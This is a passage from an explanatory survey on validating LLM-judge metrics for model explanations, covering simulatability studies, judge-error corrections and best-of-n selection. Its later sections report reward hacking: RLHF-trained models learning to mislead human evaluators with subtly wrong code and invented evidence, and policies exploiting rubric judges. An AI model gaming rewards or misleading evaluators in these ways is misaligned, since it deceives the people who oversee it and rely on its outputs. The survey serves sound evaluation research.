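For explanations, the equivalent of the source-only sentinel would be given the claim but no explanation. It could do well in a study that pools ratings across claims, as *e-ViL* did, because some claims are easier to explain than others. Pairwise comparisons of two explanations for the same claim rule this out, but the equivalent of the translation-only sentinel, given both museum explanations but not the claim or the opening hours, could still do well. If it agreed with human judgements almost as often as the full metric did, the study would have shown little about whether the metric checks explanations against the evidence.

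### The examples that raters see

Human judgements can have the same fault as an automatic score if raters lack the information they need. In many studies of feature descriptions, raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, the share of the neuron's strongest activations that the description covers. Raters can't tell whether the description also fits inputs that activate the neuron weakly or not at all.

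For the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", raters would approve the broader description "the word *stop*", because they would never see "the bus stop". A metric that correctly gave this description a lower score would disagree with the raters, and that disagreement would make the metric look worse in a validation study.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead had raters label whether the described concept appeared in images drawn from a whole dataset, then correlated the labels with the neuron's activations. Their neurons came from vision models, but the same problem arises with text. Labelling every image for one description would cost about $600 with three raters, and a small random sample would often contain no examples of a rare concept.

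They addressed this with importance sampling, showing raters more of the informative images, mainly those on which the neuron is active and an image model that takes little compute detects the concept. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weight each label by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the image's chance of selection in a uniform sample and $q(x)$ is its actual chance. An image that is ten times as likely to appear as in a uniform sample therefore counts one tenth as much. The method reached similar accuracy with about one thirtieth as many labels.

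When a concept is rare, most reports of it can be false alarms. Crowd workers mislabelled about 13% of images, and at that error rate a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. If a concept appears in 1% of images and two of three workers say it is present, the probability that it is present is only about 6%. If all three say so, the probability is about 75%. Oikarinen and colleagues calculated probabilities in this way instead of taking a majority vote, and needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

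### Artificial flaws and real ones

Some properties are hard to change without changing others. Zheng and colleagues could not run a controlled test of whether LLM judges favour their own answers, because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality. Yang and colleagues instead searched for existing answers of equal quality, defined as answers whose scores from two other LLM judges were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Experts who checked deliberately difficult pairs agreed with the resulting labels of equal or unequal quality 79.8% of the time. Some apparent self-preference in such a test could therefore be a real difference in quality that the two judges missed.

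The results also depend on which model writes the flaws. When Li, Liu and colleagues used Claude instead of GPT-4o to write the flawed explanations, judges scored up to 40 percentage points lower, even though the errors were rated about as subtle. The judges ranked in much the same order on most measures. Planted errors are therefore more useful for comparing judges than for estimating how often a judge will miss errors in practice.

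To estimate that, a team also needs to know how common the flaw is. Suppose padding reverses a judge's verdict in 60% of pairs where the worse explanation is twice as long, but only 2% of the team's pairs are like that. Padding would then change 1.2% of all verdicts. If formatting differs in 40% of the pairs and reverses the verdict in 20% of those, it would change 8%. The team can count differences in length and formatting automatically, but experts would have to read a sample of its explanations to estimate how often they leave out an important qualification.

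## Whether higher-rated explanations help people predict or decide

A metric could match human preferences on every pair and still give bad explanations higher scores, because people may prefer explanations that mislead them. Detecting this requires measuring something other than preference. Researchers mainly measure whether a reader can predict how the model will answer other questions, and whether someone working with the model makes better decisions.

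### Predicting the answer to a changed input

Counterfactual simulatability is simulatability measured on changed versions of the original input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested it in four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes changed versions of the question that the explanation should help to answer.
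3. A person reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, then predicts the model's answer to each changed question or says that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The researchers put the changed questions to the model and compare its answers with the predictions.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because, for religious reasons, people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find. The explanation was factually sound but gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would behave.

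Simulation precision is the share of predictions that turn out to be right. Let $C^*$ be the set of changed inputs that the explanation settles, $h(x')$ the answer that a reader expects for input $x'$, and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')].$$

Simulation generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of inputs in $C^*$, so it is higher when an explanation covers more varied cases. Here is an invented test of museum explanation A, "Monday is missing from the listed opening days":

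| Changed claim | Changed evidence | Reader expects | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is open on Monday | Opening hours: Monday to Sunday | True | False |
| The museum is open on Friday | Opening hours: Tuesday to Sunday | True | True |
| The library is open on Monday | Opening hours: Tuesday to Saturday | False | False |
| The museum is free on Sunday | Admission: 10 euros | Can't tell | False |

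The explanation lets the reader infer an answer for the first three inputs, and two of those answers are right, so precision is 0.67. One way to measure the similarity of two inputs is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring words such as "the". By this measure, the three pairs have similarities of 0.63, 0.44 and 0.40, which average 0.49. Generality is 1 minus that average, or 0.51.

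### Precision and plausibility

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that need several facts (the StrategyQA dataset) and on choosing which of two replies people had preferred. Each model was tested with explanations given either as reasoning before it answered or as a justification afterwards. On StrategyQA, where three people judged each changed question, precision was between 77% and 84%. Reasoning first made no clear difference.

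The researchers also asked people to rate how plausible the four explanations for each input were. Among explanations of the same input, the average Spearman correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.021. If both are roughly normally distributed, a metric that perfectly reproduced the plausibility ratings would pick the more precise of two explanations about 51% of the time.

The scores were very noisy, but noise is unlikely to have masked a strong correlation. Individual raters' plausibility scores correlated at only 0.376, and each precision score on StrategyQA came from about six usable questions. But for a true correlation of 0.3 to appear as 0.02, the precision scores would have to be about 99% noise.

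The result is limited in scope because all four explanations came from capable models working normally. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, and readers would probably find many of those explanations less plausible too. Plausibility may therefore help distinguish good explanations from terrible ones, but not identify the best guide among several decent ones.

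Chen and colleagues measured predictions only from readers who had seen the explanation, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. Readers who saw only the original question and answer might have done nearly as well.

### Predictions with and without the explanation

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing comparison by having 28 people predict GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. The study used 50 StrategyQA questions and seven changed versions of each. Language models wrote three of the versions freely, and the other four followed set patterns, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

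The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than the gain in accuracy could justify. That gain is about 15 predictions out of 700. It would be statistically significant only if the explanations had changed fewer than about 60 predictions in total, from right to wrong or wrong to right.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped most when they named a criterion that participants could apply to the new question and that GPT-4 also applied. Sometimes a persuasive detail led participants to abandon a correct first guess. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

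The same kind of explanation helped language models much more. Hong and Roth had two LLM judges make predictions about three models, including GPT-4. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also found clear gains when language models made the predictions. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets. A typical input described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. It was paired with another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Using real records avoids a problem in the earlier method, where language models sometimes wrote changed questions that tested general knowledge.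 For instance, an explanation comparing the weights of a hummingbird and a pea doesn't help with a question about a pea and a dollar bill unless the reader knows the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

Five language models predicted each answer with and without the explanation. The researchers report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

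Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with the predictor's accuracy without an explanation in place of chance. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, so explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The gain also depended on the subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

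Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and the predictors kept 88% to 95% of this gain. A sensible argument for the same answer was therefore nearly as useful as the model's own explanation. The remaining 5% to 12% is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information specific to its own behaviour.

In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader could not have detected this inconsistency by judging how reasonable the principle sounded.

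*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tests how well different kinds of explanation help GPT-5-mini predict three small models' answers to 1,204 changed questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the models' answers by 18 to 24 percentage points, and justifications written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4. Fluent wording did not help. A fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence raised the share by 10 to 17 points, but when a language model rewrote such evidence more smoothly, the gain was only about 2 points. The rewriting model had to produce one concise sentence, so it may have dropped details that GPT-5-mini needed.

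These three studies compare predictions made with an explanation to predictions made without one. They don't test whether higher-rated explanations produce larger gains. Chen and colleagues didn't test this either. They compared plausibility with precision but didn't collect predictions made without an explanation.

### Forecasts of household energy use

People may want an explanation to help them decide whether to trust a particular output, as well as to predict a model's answers. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations for this purpose, using a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. A standard method computes how much each input raised or lowered the forecast, and a language model turns those numbers into prose. Automatic judges had rated such explanations highly in an earlier study, *From XAI to Stories* (2026). The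 new experiments used the kind that had scored best, with averages of 4.29 out of 5 for GPT-4o's explanations and 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1's.

The same two language models also served as the readers. In each row below, the two conditions gave readers the same numbers and differed only in the written explanation.

| Task | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
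| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

In the third row, explanations accompanied only the five earlier weeks. None of the accuracy differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. The paper concludes that explanations do not improve accuracy, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. In the second row, for instance, explanations could have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.79 to 2.37.

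The last row shows the most worrying result. Lukassen and colleagues created unreliable forecasts by altering the figures for previous weeks, so that use looked too low in winter and too high in summer. The explanations described the altered figures as if they made sense. Readers mistook 70% of these forecasts for reliable ones when they saw no explanation, and 85% when they saw one.

A further experiment tested whether the explanation's content mattered. Readers estimated the size of the error with no explanation, with the right one, or with a wrong one written for a different week. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one, and average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. The wrong explanation raised confidence almost as much as the right one, but both increases were small, and the increase from the wrong explanation fell just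 short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

The study included no low-rated explanations, so it can't show whether usefulness rises with quality scores. It does show that an explanation can score above 4 out of 5 without being useful, at least for these readers.

### Decisions made by people

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Some also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), but explanations made people follow the predictions more often, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

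Overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm. If the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people five percentage points more likely to follow any prediction, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, even though people accept more of the AI's errors and are no better at spotting them. A study should report how often people follow accurate predictions separately from how often they correct wrong ones.

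Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the value of explanations depends on the task. In their first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, even though accuracy did not improve at that stage.

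Their study of 80 people answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, had a very different result. The AI was right on 60% of the questions.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
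| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the language model's explanations, people followed more correct answers, corrected more wrong ones, and did better than the AI working alone. They also gave these explanations the highest average ratings for clarity, understanding and trust, so a metric trained to match their ratings would have ranked the most useful form of help highest. One possible reason for the difference is that people can check a verbal argument against the text of a logic question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern.

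The explanations people rate highest don't always help them most. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's trust in and preference for different styles of explanation did not predict how well they performed on the same decision tasks.

### Invented reasons for film recommendations

Readers may also prefer an explanation that cannot be true. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) studied a system that recommends films by following links between films, actors, genres and users. They gave a language model different amounts of information and asked it to explain each recommendation. 216 people and 14 LLM judges rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including satisfaction, transparency and persuasiveness.

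| Information given to the writer, besides the film | People's average | LLM judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Type of reader and aim of the explanation | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Type of reader, aim and viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Type of reader and viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The links that led to the recommendation | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest ratings to explanations whose writer didn't know what the user had watched or how the system had chosen the film. The writer made up a viewing history or a favourite genre instead. Only the explanations in the last row drew on the system's actual reason, and both people and LLM judges rated them lowest. In a validation study, this agreement would have counted in the judges' favour.

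Length may explain part of this result. The explanations in the last row were the shortest, at about 28 words. Longer explanations generally received higher ratings, with a correlation between word count and rating of 0.458 for people and 0.506 for LLM judges. By the usual conversion, a rule that always chose the longer explanation would match people's average ratings on about 66% of pairs. Unlike the controlled length tests, this study didn't vary length separately from content, so it can't show how much of the preference was for length and how much for a personal story.

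The participants would also have had difficulty noticing the made-up details, because they had to imagine being the user and saw only three of the user's recent films. Someone reading about their own viewing habits might have objected to an invented favourite genre.

### When preference is the right target

If a team wants explanations that users find readable or satisfying, asking users is the right test, and a metric that predicts their answers measures what the team needs. Users' ratings are weaker evidence of transparency than of satisfaction, because users know whether an explanation satisfied them but can be wrong about whether it gave the true reason for a recommendation.

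Outcome tests also have limits. A good result on one task may not carry over to another, as the visual puzzles and logic questions show. Results can also depend on which questions are used within a task. In Hong and Roth's study with people, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six, depending on how the researchers had changed the questions. Each figure comes from only 100 predictions, so some of the variation is chance. An explanation can also be useful for one purpose and useless for another. A developer looking for flaws in a fact-checking model needs to predict its errors, while a visitor to the museum only needs to know whether to believe the answer.

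A team should choose an outcome that resembles the explanations' intended use before it decides whether a metric is good enough. If the explanations are meant to help people catch errors, the test needs enough wrong answers to measure how often people catch them.

### Language models in place of human readers

Several of these studies used language models as readers because human predictions are expensive. Whether this substitute needs its own validation depends on what the study claims. Mayne and colleagues argue that explanations contain information about a model's behaviour. If a language model predicts that behaviour better with the explanation, this is good evidence for their claim, because the researchers can check each prediction against what the explained model did, without human judgement. A study that claims explanations help people also needs evidence that people can use the information.

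Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could substitute for people. On StrategyQA, its predictions agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.486, close to the 0.504 between people, while GPT-3.5 reached only 0.339. They still used people for that dataset, and GPT-4 only for the task of choosing between replies. On that task, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another (0.296 against 0.265), but both figures are low.

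Even if a language model matches most of people's individual predictions, its results may give a wrong estimate of how much explanations help people. Suppose people predict 61 of 100 yes-or-no answers correctly without explanations and 63 with them, a gain of two. A model that matches 80 of their 100 predictions in each condition could get anywhere from 41 to 81 answers right without explanations and from 43 to 83 with them, so its gain could be anywhere from −38 to +42.

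In Hong and Roth's study with people, the LLM judge was a poor substitute for human participants. It matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, when guessing would match about half. The judges also gained 15 to 31 points on average from the explanations, while people gained 2. These gains aren't fully comparable, because people saw only GPT-4's explanations for a subset of the questions. The judges could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation. Still, using only the judges would have greatly overstated how much the explanations helped these participants.

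The substitute could also err in the other direction. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent explanations would mislead people even more than they misled the language models, but have not tested this. Researchers could test it by giving people and the language model the same items, with and without explanations, and comparing how much each gains from the explanations. If the gains are similar on that sample, the language model becomes a more credible substitute for people on the remaining items of the same kind.

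## What happens when texts are selected by the score

A team that has validated a metric might use it to compare two systems by their average scores, to pick the best of several explanations for each claim, or to train a model to write explanations that score higher. To compare systems, the team needs to know how often the metric is wrong about each system's output to correct the averages. To pick the best explanation, it needs evidence that the metric ranks explanations of the same claim correctly. Training changes the explanations, so the team needs evidence that the metric still works on explanations written after training. Most experiments on these uses concern chatbot answers, programs and medical advice, but the same problems can arise with explanations.

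### Comparing systems: correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose people would accept 20% of a system's explanations, and an LLM judge accepts 30% of the bad ones and rejects 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 explanations, the judge accepts 18 of the 20 good ones and 24 of the 80 bad ones. Its acceptance rate is 42%, more than twice the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let $\theta$ be the true rate and $p$ the rate that the judge reports. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of good explanations that it accepts (here 0.9), and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of bad ones that it rejects (here 0.7). The judge's acceptances consist of good explanations rightly accepted and bad ones wrongly accepted:

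$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = \theta(q_0+q_1-1) + (1-q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1} = \frac{0.42+0.70-1}{0.70+0.90-1} = \frac{0.12}{0.60} = 0.20.$$

The formula requires $q_0 + q_1$ to be greater than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the judge accepts good and bad explanations equally often, and its verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

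If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, its raw rates rank them correctly but understate the gap. The judge would report a rate of 54% for a second system with a true rate of 40%, so a true gap of 20 points would look like 12.

The team has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from explanations that both people and the judge have assessed. Suppose the judge assesses 1,000 explanations and people label a random 200 of them. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 31% for the corrected rate. The 200 human labels alone would give a narrower interval, about 14% to 26%. The correction removes the bias but increases the uncertainty, because it divides by 0.60. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. GPT-4.1-mini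 was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

The correction still works if the labelled sample has a different true rate, as long as the judge's error rates are the same. Simply subtracting the average difference between the judge's verdicts and people's doesn't work in that case. If people accept 50% of the labelled sample, the judge accepts 60% of it. The team would then subtract 10 points from 42% and get 32% instead of 20%.

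Both methods can fail when the error rates differ between systems. Suppose a second system also has a true rate of 20%, but it writes more fluently and the judge accepts 40% of its bad explanations. The judge then accepts 50% of the system's explanations overall. Correcting that figure with the first system's error rates gives 33%, so the correction widens the false gap between the systems from 8 points to 13.

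*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger error of this kind. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen's answers but only 1.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

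Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each system and comparing them before using a shared correction. Similar estimates don't guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the data were consistent with equal judge quality for the two models. The models were almost exactly equal, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Methods with separate human labels for each model did better, but the most reliable of them overestimated Gemma's lead in biology, estimating it at about 14 to 15 points.

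If the judge's errors depend on a known property such as length, a team can group the texts by that property, correct each group separately and average the results, as Lee and colleagues suggest on their conference poster.

### Choosing the best of several texts

Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates, a method called best-of-*n*, depends only on how the metric ranks texts for the same input. An overall correlation also reflects whether the metric and people agree on which inputs tend to get good texts. Here are invented scores out of 10 for two explanations of each of two claims:

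| Claim | Explanation | People's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | A | 9 | 8 |
| Museum | B | 7 | 9 |
| Vaccine | A | 4 | 3 |
| Vaccine | B | 2 | 4 |

The overall correlation is 0.84, but the judge picks the worse explanation both times. Its scores correlate with people's because both rate the museum explanations higher than the vaccine ones. To separate the two kinds of agreement, let $S$ be the judge's score, $O$ people's score and $X$ the claim. The covariance, which is the numerator of the correlation, splits into two parts:

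$$\operatorname{Cov}(S,O) = \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[S\mid X],\,\mathbb{E}[O\mid X]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(S,O\mid X)\bigr].$$

The first term, which compares the claims' average scores, is 6.25 here. The second, which compares explanations of the same claim, is −0.5. Subtracting each claim's average from its scores leaves differences with a correlation of −1. The source-only sentinel, which scored translations without seeing them, did well across sentences for the same reason.

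In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Three answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5's scores correlated with the dataset's reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores.

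Landesberg reports the result of selection as recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge captures:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}}.$$

Each term is an average reference score. In one of the paper's examples, four answers have scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages about 0.74, so selection could gain at most about 0.16. GPT-5's recovery over the 5,000 prompts was 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among four.

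Among five judges tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five.

Easy comparisons can hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at ranking the original four answers. Standard pairwise validation avoids the between-prompt problem, but it usually compares explanations from different systems. A team using best-of-*n* often draws all its candidates from one system, and these may be much more alike and harder to rank. In a pilot of this kind, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was only 2.2%, but the pilot had 24 prompts and used another language model as the reference.

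### Tied scores and direct comparison

Part of GPT-5's low recovery came from ties. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same prompt received the same score about two thirds of the time. When neither the judge nor the reference had a tie, they preferred the same answer in 67.6% of pairs. Giving half credit for ties reduces this to 55.2%. The two figures imply that only about 30% of pairs were untied:

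$$0.295 \times 67.6\% + 0.705 \times 50\% \approx 55.2\%.$$

The lower figure is the relevant one here, because best-of-*n* has to choose one answer even when several tie.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In the 3,662 pairs that were tied under separate scoring but not in the reference, direct comparison agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore often distinguish answers that it had scored the same.

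This result comes from choices between two answers, and the 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer. The advantage of direct comparison disappeared in a stricter test with four answers, where the judge compared every pair. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with direct comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores, while GPT-5's was 68.6% with direct comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores. The direct comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was so much higher than in the main experiment that the two experiments aren't directly comparable. A team should therefore test the procedure it plans to use, with the same number of candidates.

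All the main figures also depend on reference scores that Landesberg took from the released data without checking them against new human judgements. The figures show how far the judge's choices fall short of those scores, which may not match what people would choose.

### Why training favours the metric's errors

Choosing the highest score favours texts that the metric overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate this with a score $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is true quality and $Z$ is independent error. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected quality of a text with score $\hat x$ is

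$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\,\hat x.$$

If quality and error vary equally, a text that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better, and the other 2 points are error. In this model, average quality still rises with the score, but more slowly.

Training a model to score higher can make its explanations worse if the score rewards a flaw. Suppose a judge gives higher scores to explanations that quote evidence but cannot check the quotations. If 2% of the explanations in the validation sample contain invented quotations, this weakness has little effect on measured agreement. But invented quotations may become common during training because they raise the score, and the original agreement figure then no longer describes the judge's accuracy on the model's explanations.

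Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. A bias that is the same for every text can't cause this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that such a bias shifts every score by the same amount, so it cannot make a stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise.

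To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao and colleagues measured the effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then used the smaller models' scores for best-of-*n* selection or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the large model's scores for the resulting answers first rose and then fell, while the small model's scores kept rising.

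For best-of-*n*, the large model's score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and beyond that point choosing from more candidates makes the selected answer worse. For four candidates $d$ is about 0.8, and for 1,000 it is about 2.4, so a metric that is safe for choosing among four texts may be harmful among 1,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons generally gave better results. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and derived a new law that fits the results closely. Neither study tests whether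 people's judgements follow the same curve.

### Training that raised approval without raising correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used real human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to raise a score that predicts human approval. In the programming experiment, a program's score was whether it passed its two simplest unit tests, because evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The score's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, which is nearly human-level by the usual standard, since the correlation between two people's verdicts was 0.63.

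After the model was trained, the share of its programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. The trained model wrote more programs that contained errors but passed the evaluators' tests, and its code was harder to read. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

The researchers found the same pattern with questions about long passages, where the model also had to argue for its answer. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points with the two reward models they tried, with almost no gain in correctness. With one of them, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Some of the trained model's arguments used invented or misleadingly selected evidence.

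Wen and colleagues detected the problem because they had the correct answers. Asking people to approve or reject fresh outputs would not have revealed it, because approval had risen. A team that trains a model to write convincing explanations faces the same risk, since plausible explanations can mislead readers. It would need a test such as predicting the model's answers to changed inputs. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and gave evaluators only 3 minutes per question or 10 per program, so the effect may differ in size for newer models or more careful readers.

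### Training against rubrics

Recent experiments often use a rubric written for each prompt. An LLM judge checks an answer against each criterion, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and compared the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

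Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria. When the researchers trained a model against it, its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Of the criteria that the model newly gained credit for at each stage of training, all three panel members rejected 39% at first and 65% by the end. GPT-OSS-120B, which had 92.1% agreement before training, left the model with fewer errors to exploit, and the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

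But even an accurate judge can only apply the criteria it is given. When the three models on the panel used the rubrics, they preferred the answers of the model trained against GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

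*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a similar problem to the way rubrics add up points. After training on medical questions, a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians and not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. To see why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The researchers also tried grouping related criteria so that an answer earned points only by meeting the whole group, and added conditions that cancelled a group's points. After training with these changes, the model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, which was better than 26.0 but still far below the untrained model's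 score. A language model, not physicians, applied the criteria.

The harm was not universal, and training with rubrics can improve more than the rubric score. In writing and dialogue, two LLM judges without rubrics both preferred the model trained with the ordinary rubric reward to the untrained one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also reports gains on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers.

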